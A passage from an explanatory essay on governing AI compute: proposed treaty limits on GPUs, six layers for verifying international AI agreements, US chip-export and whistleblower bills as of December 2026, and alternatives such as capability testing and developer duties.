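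The 40-card limit would probably fall over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over abilities, the treaty would have to lower the limit at the same rate, to about 13 cards after one year, four after two and one or two after three. Limits that low would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, which they consider wrong and are unsure is possible. They therefore propose restricting research on better AI algorithms as well, which they call regrettable but necessary.

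### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with any rules they agree on. Their working paper, which draws on 18 interviews with experts, covers only computations that need thousands of high-end chips for several months. They leave out smaller uses partly to avoid intruding on consumer hardware.

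A state would have to show that its declared AI work followed the rules and that it had no undeclared work in known data centres or elsewhere. Baker and colleagues identify six sets of methods, each of which could verify all of this on its own if fully developed. They call these sets layers because one may detect a violation that another misses.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
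| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems; states may not trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, and a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work to see whether the two agree | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
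| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Depends on how well they can recognise a false answer |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agencies | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

The last three are available now. The technical layers need years of development, but two of them could work with existing chips, because engineers would attach the taps and sensors from outside.

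These methods suit a company's linked data centres much better than a network of volunteers. Baker and colleagues count chips at many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, so a company could not avoid the rules by building smaller sites. They also want states to look for large decentralised collections of chips. But taps and sensors must be installed in a building, and interviews require a workforce. With thousands of independent owners, states would mostly have to rely on intelligence and on tips from participants. That might be enough, since a training run open to the public is hard to keep secret.

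### American bills in December 2026

The American proposals closest to becoming law are much narrower. They are meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China and would not require Americans to register gaming cards.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March. That version did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it let the department waive some requirements. According to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the department would have up to a year to act and could choose from several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits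 should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

In March the chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November the company announced that many foreign cloud companies would have to use Nvidia's software, which can report where their chips are. That makes it hard to argue that tracking data-centre chips is infeasible.

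By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century, and the President had to sign it.

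Two bills on whistleblowers have not become law. One, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate but still needs a vote in the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would give people who provide original information about illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and would bar employers from punishing them for it. It would also require the Bureau of Industry and Security to open a secure website within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days.

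The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers a wider range of wrongdoing but offers no reward. It would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who reported security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill's sponsor tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. Sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills if they do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

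### Privacy, cost and concentrated power

Privacy is the objection that matters most to ordinary owners. A register or a location check reveals who has a chip and where, and a record of the chip's work could reveal a company's secrets or a patient's data. Baker and colleagues answer that states can limit checks to very large users and run them on sealed computers, which would give inspectors little more than a pass or a fail. Ansari thinks the conflict remains, because stronger privacy always leaves the inspector with weaker proof. Limiting checks to large data centres is a better protection than sealed computers, which rely on unfinished technology.

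Location checks are cheap, but separate trusted computers, tamper-proof enclosures and new chips would cost more, and some older chips might need replacing. The chip industry could also benefit. The United States currently blocks sales of its best chips to whole countries, and Baker and colleagues argue that it could allow more of those sales if buyers could prove how they used the chips.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Whoever can withhold a licence can switch off another country's computers, and at present that would mostly be the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, works with the consent of its members and cannot turn off a power station remotely. Some designers would therefore require a majority of several governments to approve each use of the switch, but Ansari found no detailed plan for this. The draft treaty would begin with a council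 of only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects companies to build one soon, because anyone who doubts that would be accepting the plan's surveillance for very little benefit.

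### Oversight without tracking chips

Governments can also place duties on developers without knowing where their chips are. California and New York already impose some duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company has offices, accounts and customers, so a regulator can find it however many sites it uses for training. Congress is considering national duties too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. These duties miss anonymous groups and small companies, but none of these has yet trained a model near the frontier.

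A government could instead base duties on what a model can do. The developer, or a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would test whether the model gave real help with something like a biological weapon, and stricter rules would apply if it did. This would catch a dangerous small model that no compute threshold covers. It would also work for models that a network trains and releases openly, because a regulator can download and test them.

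Testers can't measure a model's abilities until it is finished, and by then its weights may already be public. If they are, the government can only warn people. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit abilities directly, and that they set limits in FLOP only because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

Rules on use apply to whoever uses a model, such as a lender who rejects applicants with it or a criminal who writes fraudulent messages. They treat a desktop owner and a large company alike, and they place no burden on people who use their GPUs harmlessly. But they usually take effect after the harm, which is acceptable for fraud but not for an epidemic.

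In the worst cases, governments would have to prepare for abilities that they cannot keep from spreading. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system of checks could hold back a particular ability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see oversight of the largest training runs as a way to learn early what new models can do, so that people can build defences before those abilities become widespread. For example, software companies could use the best models to find and fix weaknesses in their products. Scher and colleagues think this approach will fail for at least one technology, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to carry out than to defend against.

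Epoch AI estimates that the models that run on one gaming card are only 6 to 12 months behind the best, which leaves little time to prepare. Making vaccines, replacing old software and training hospital staff can take years, so much of that work would have to start before anyone had trained the model that made it necessary.
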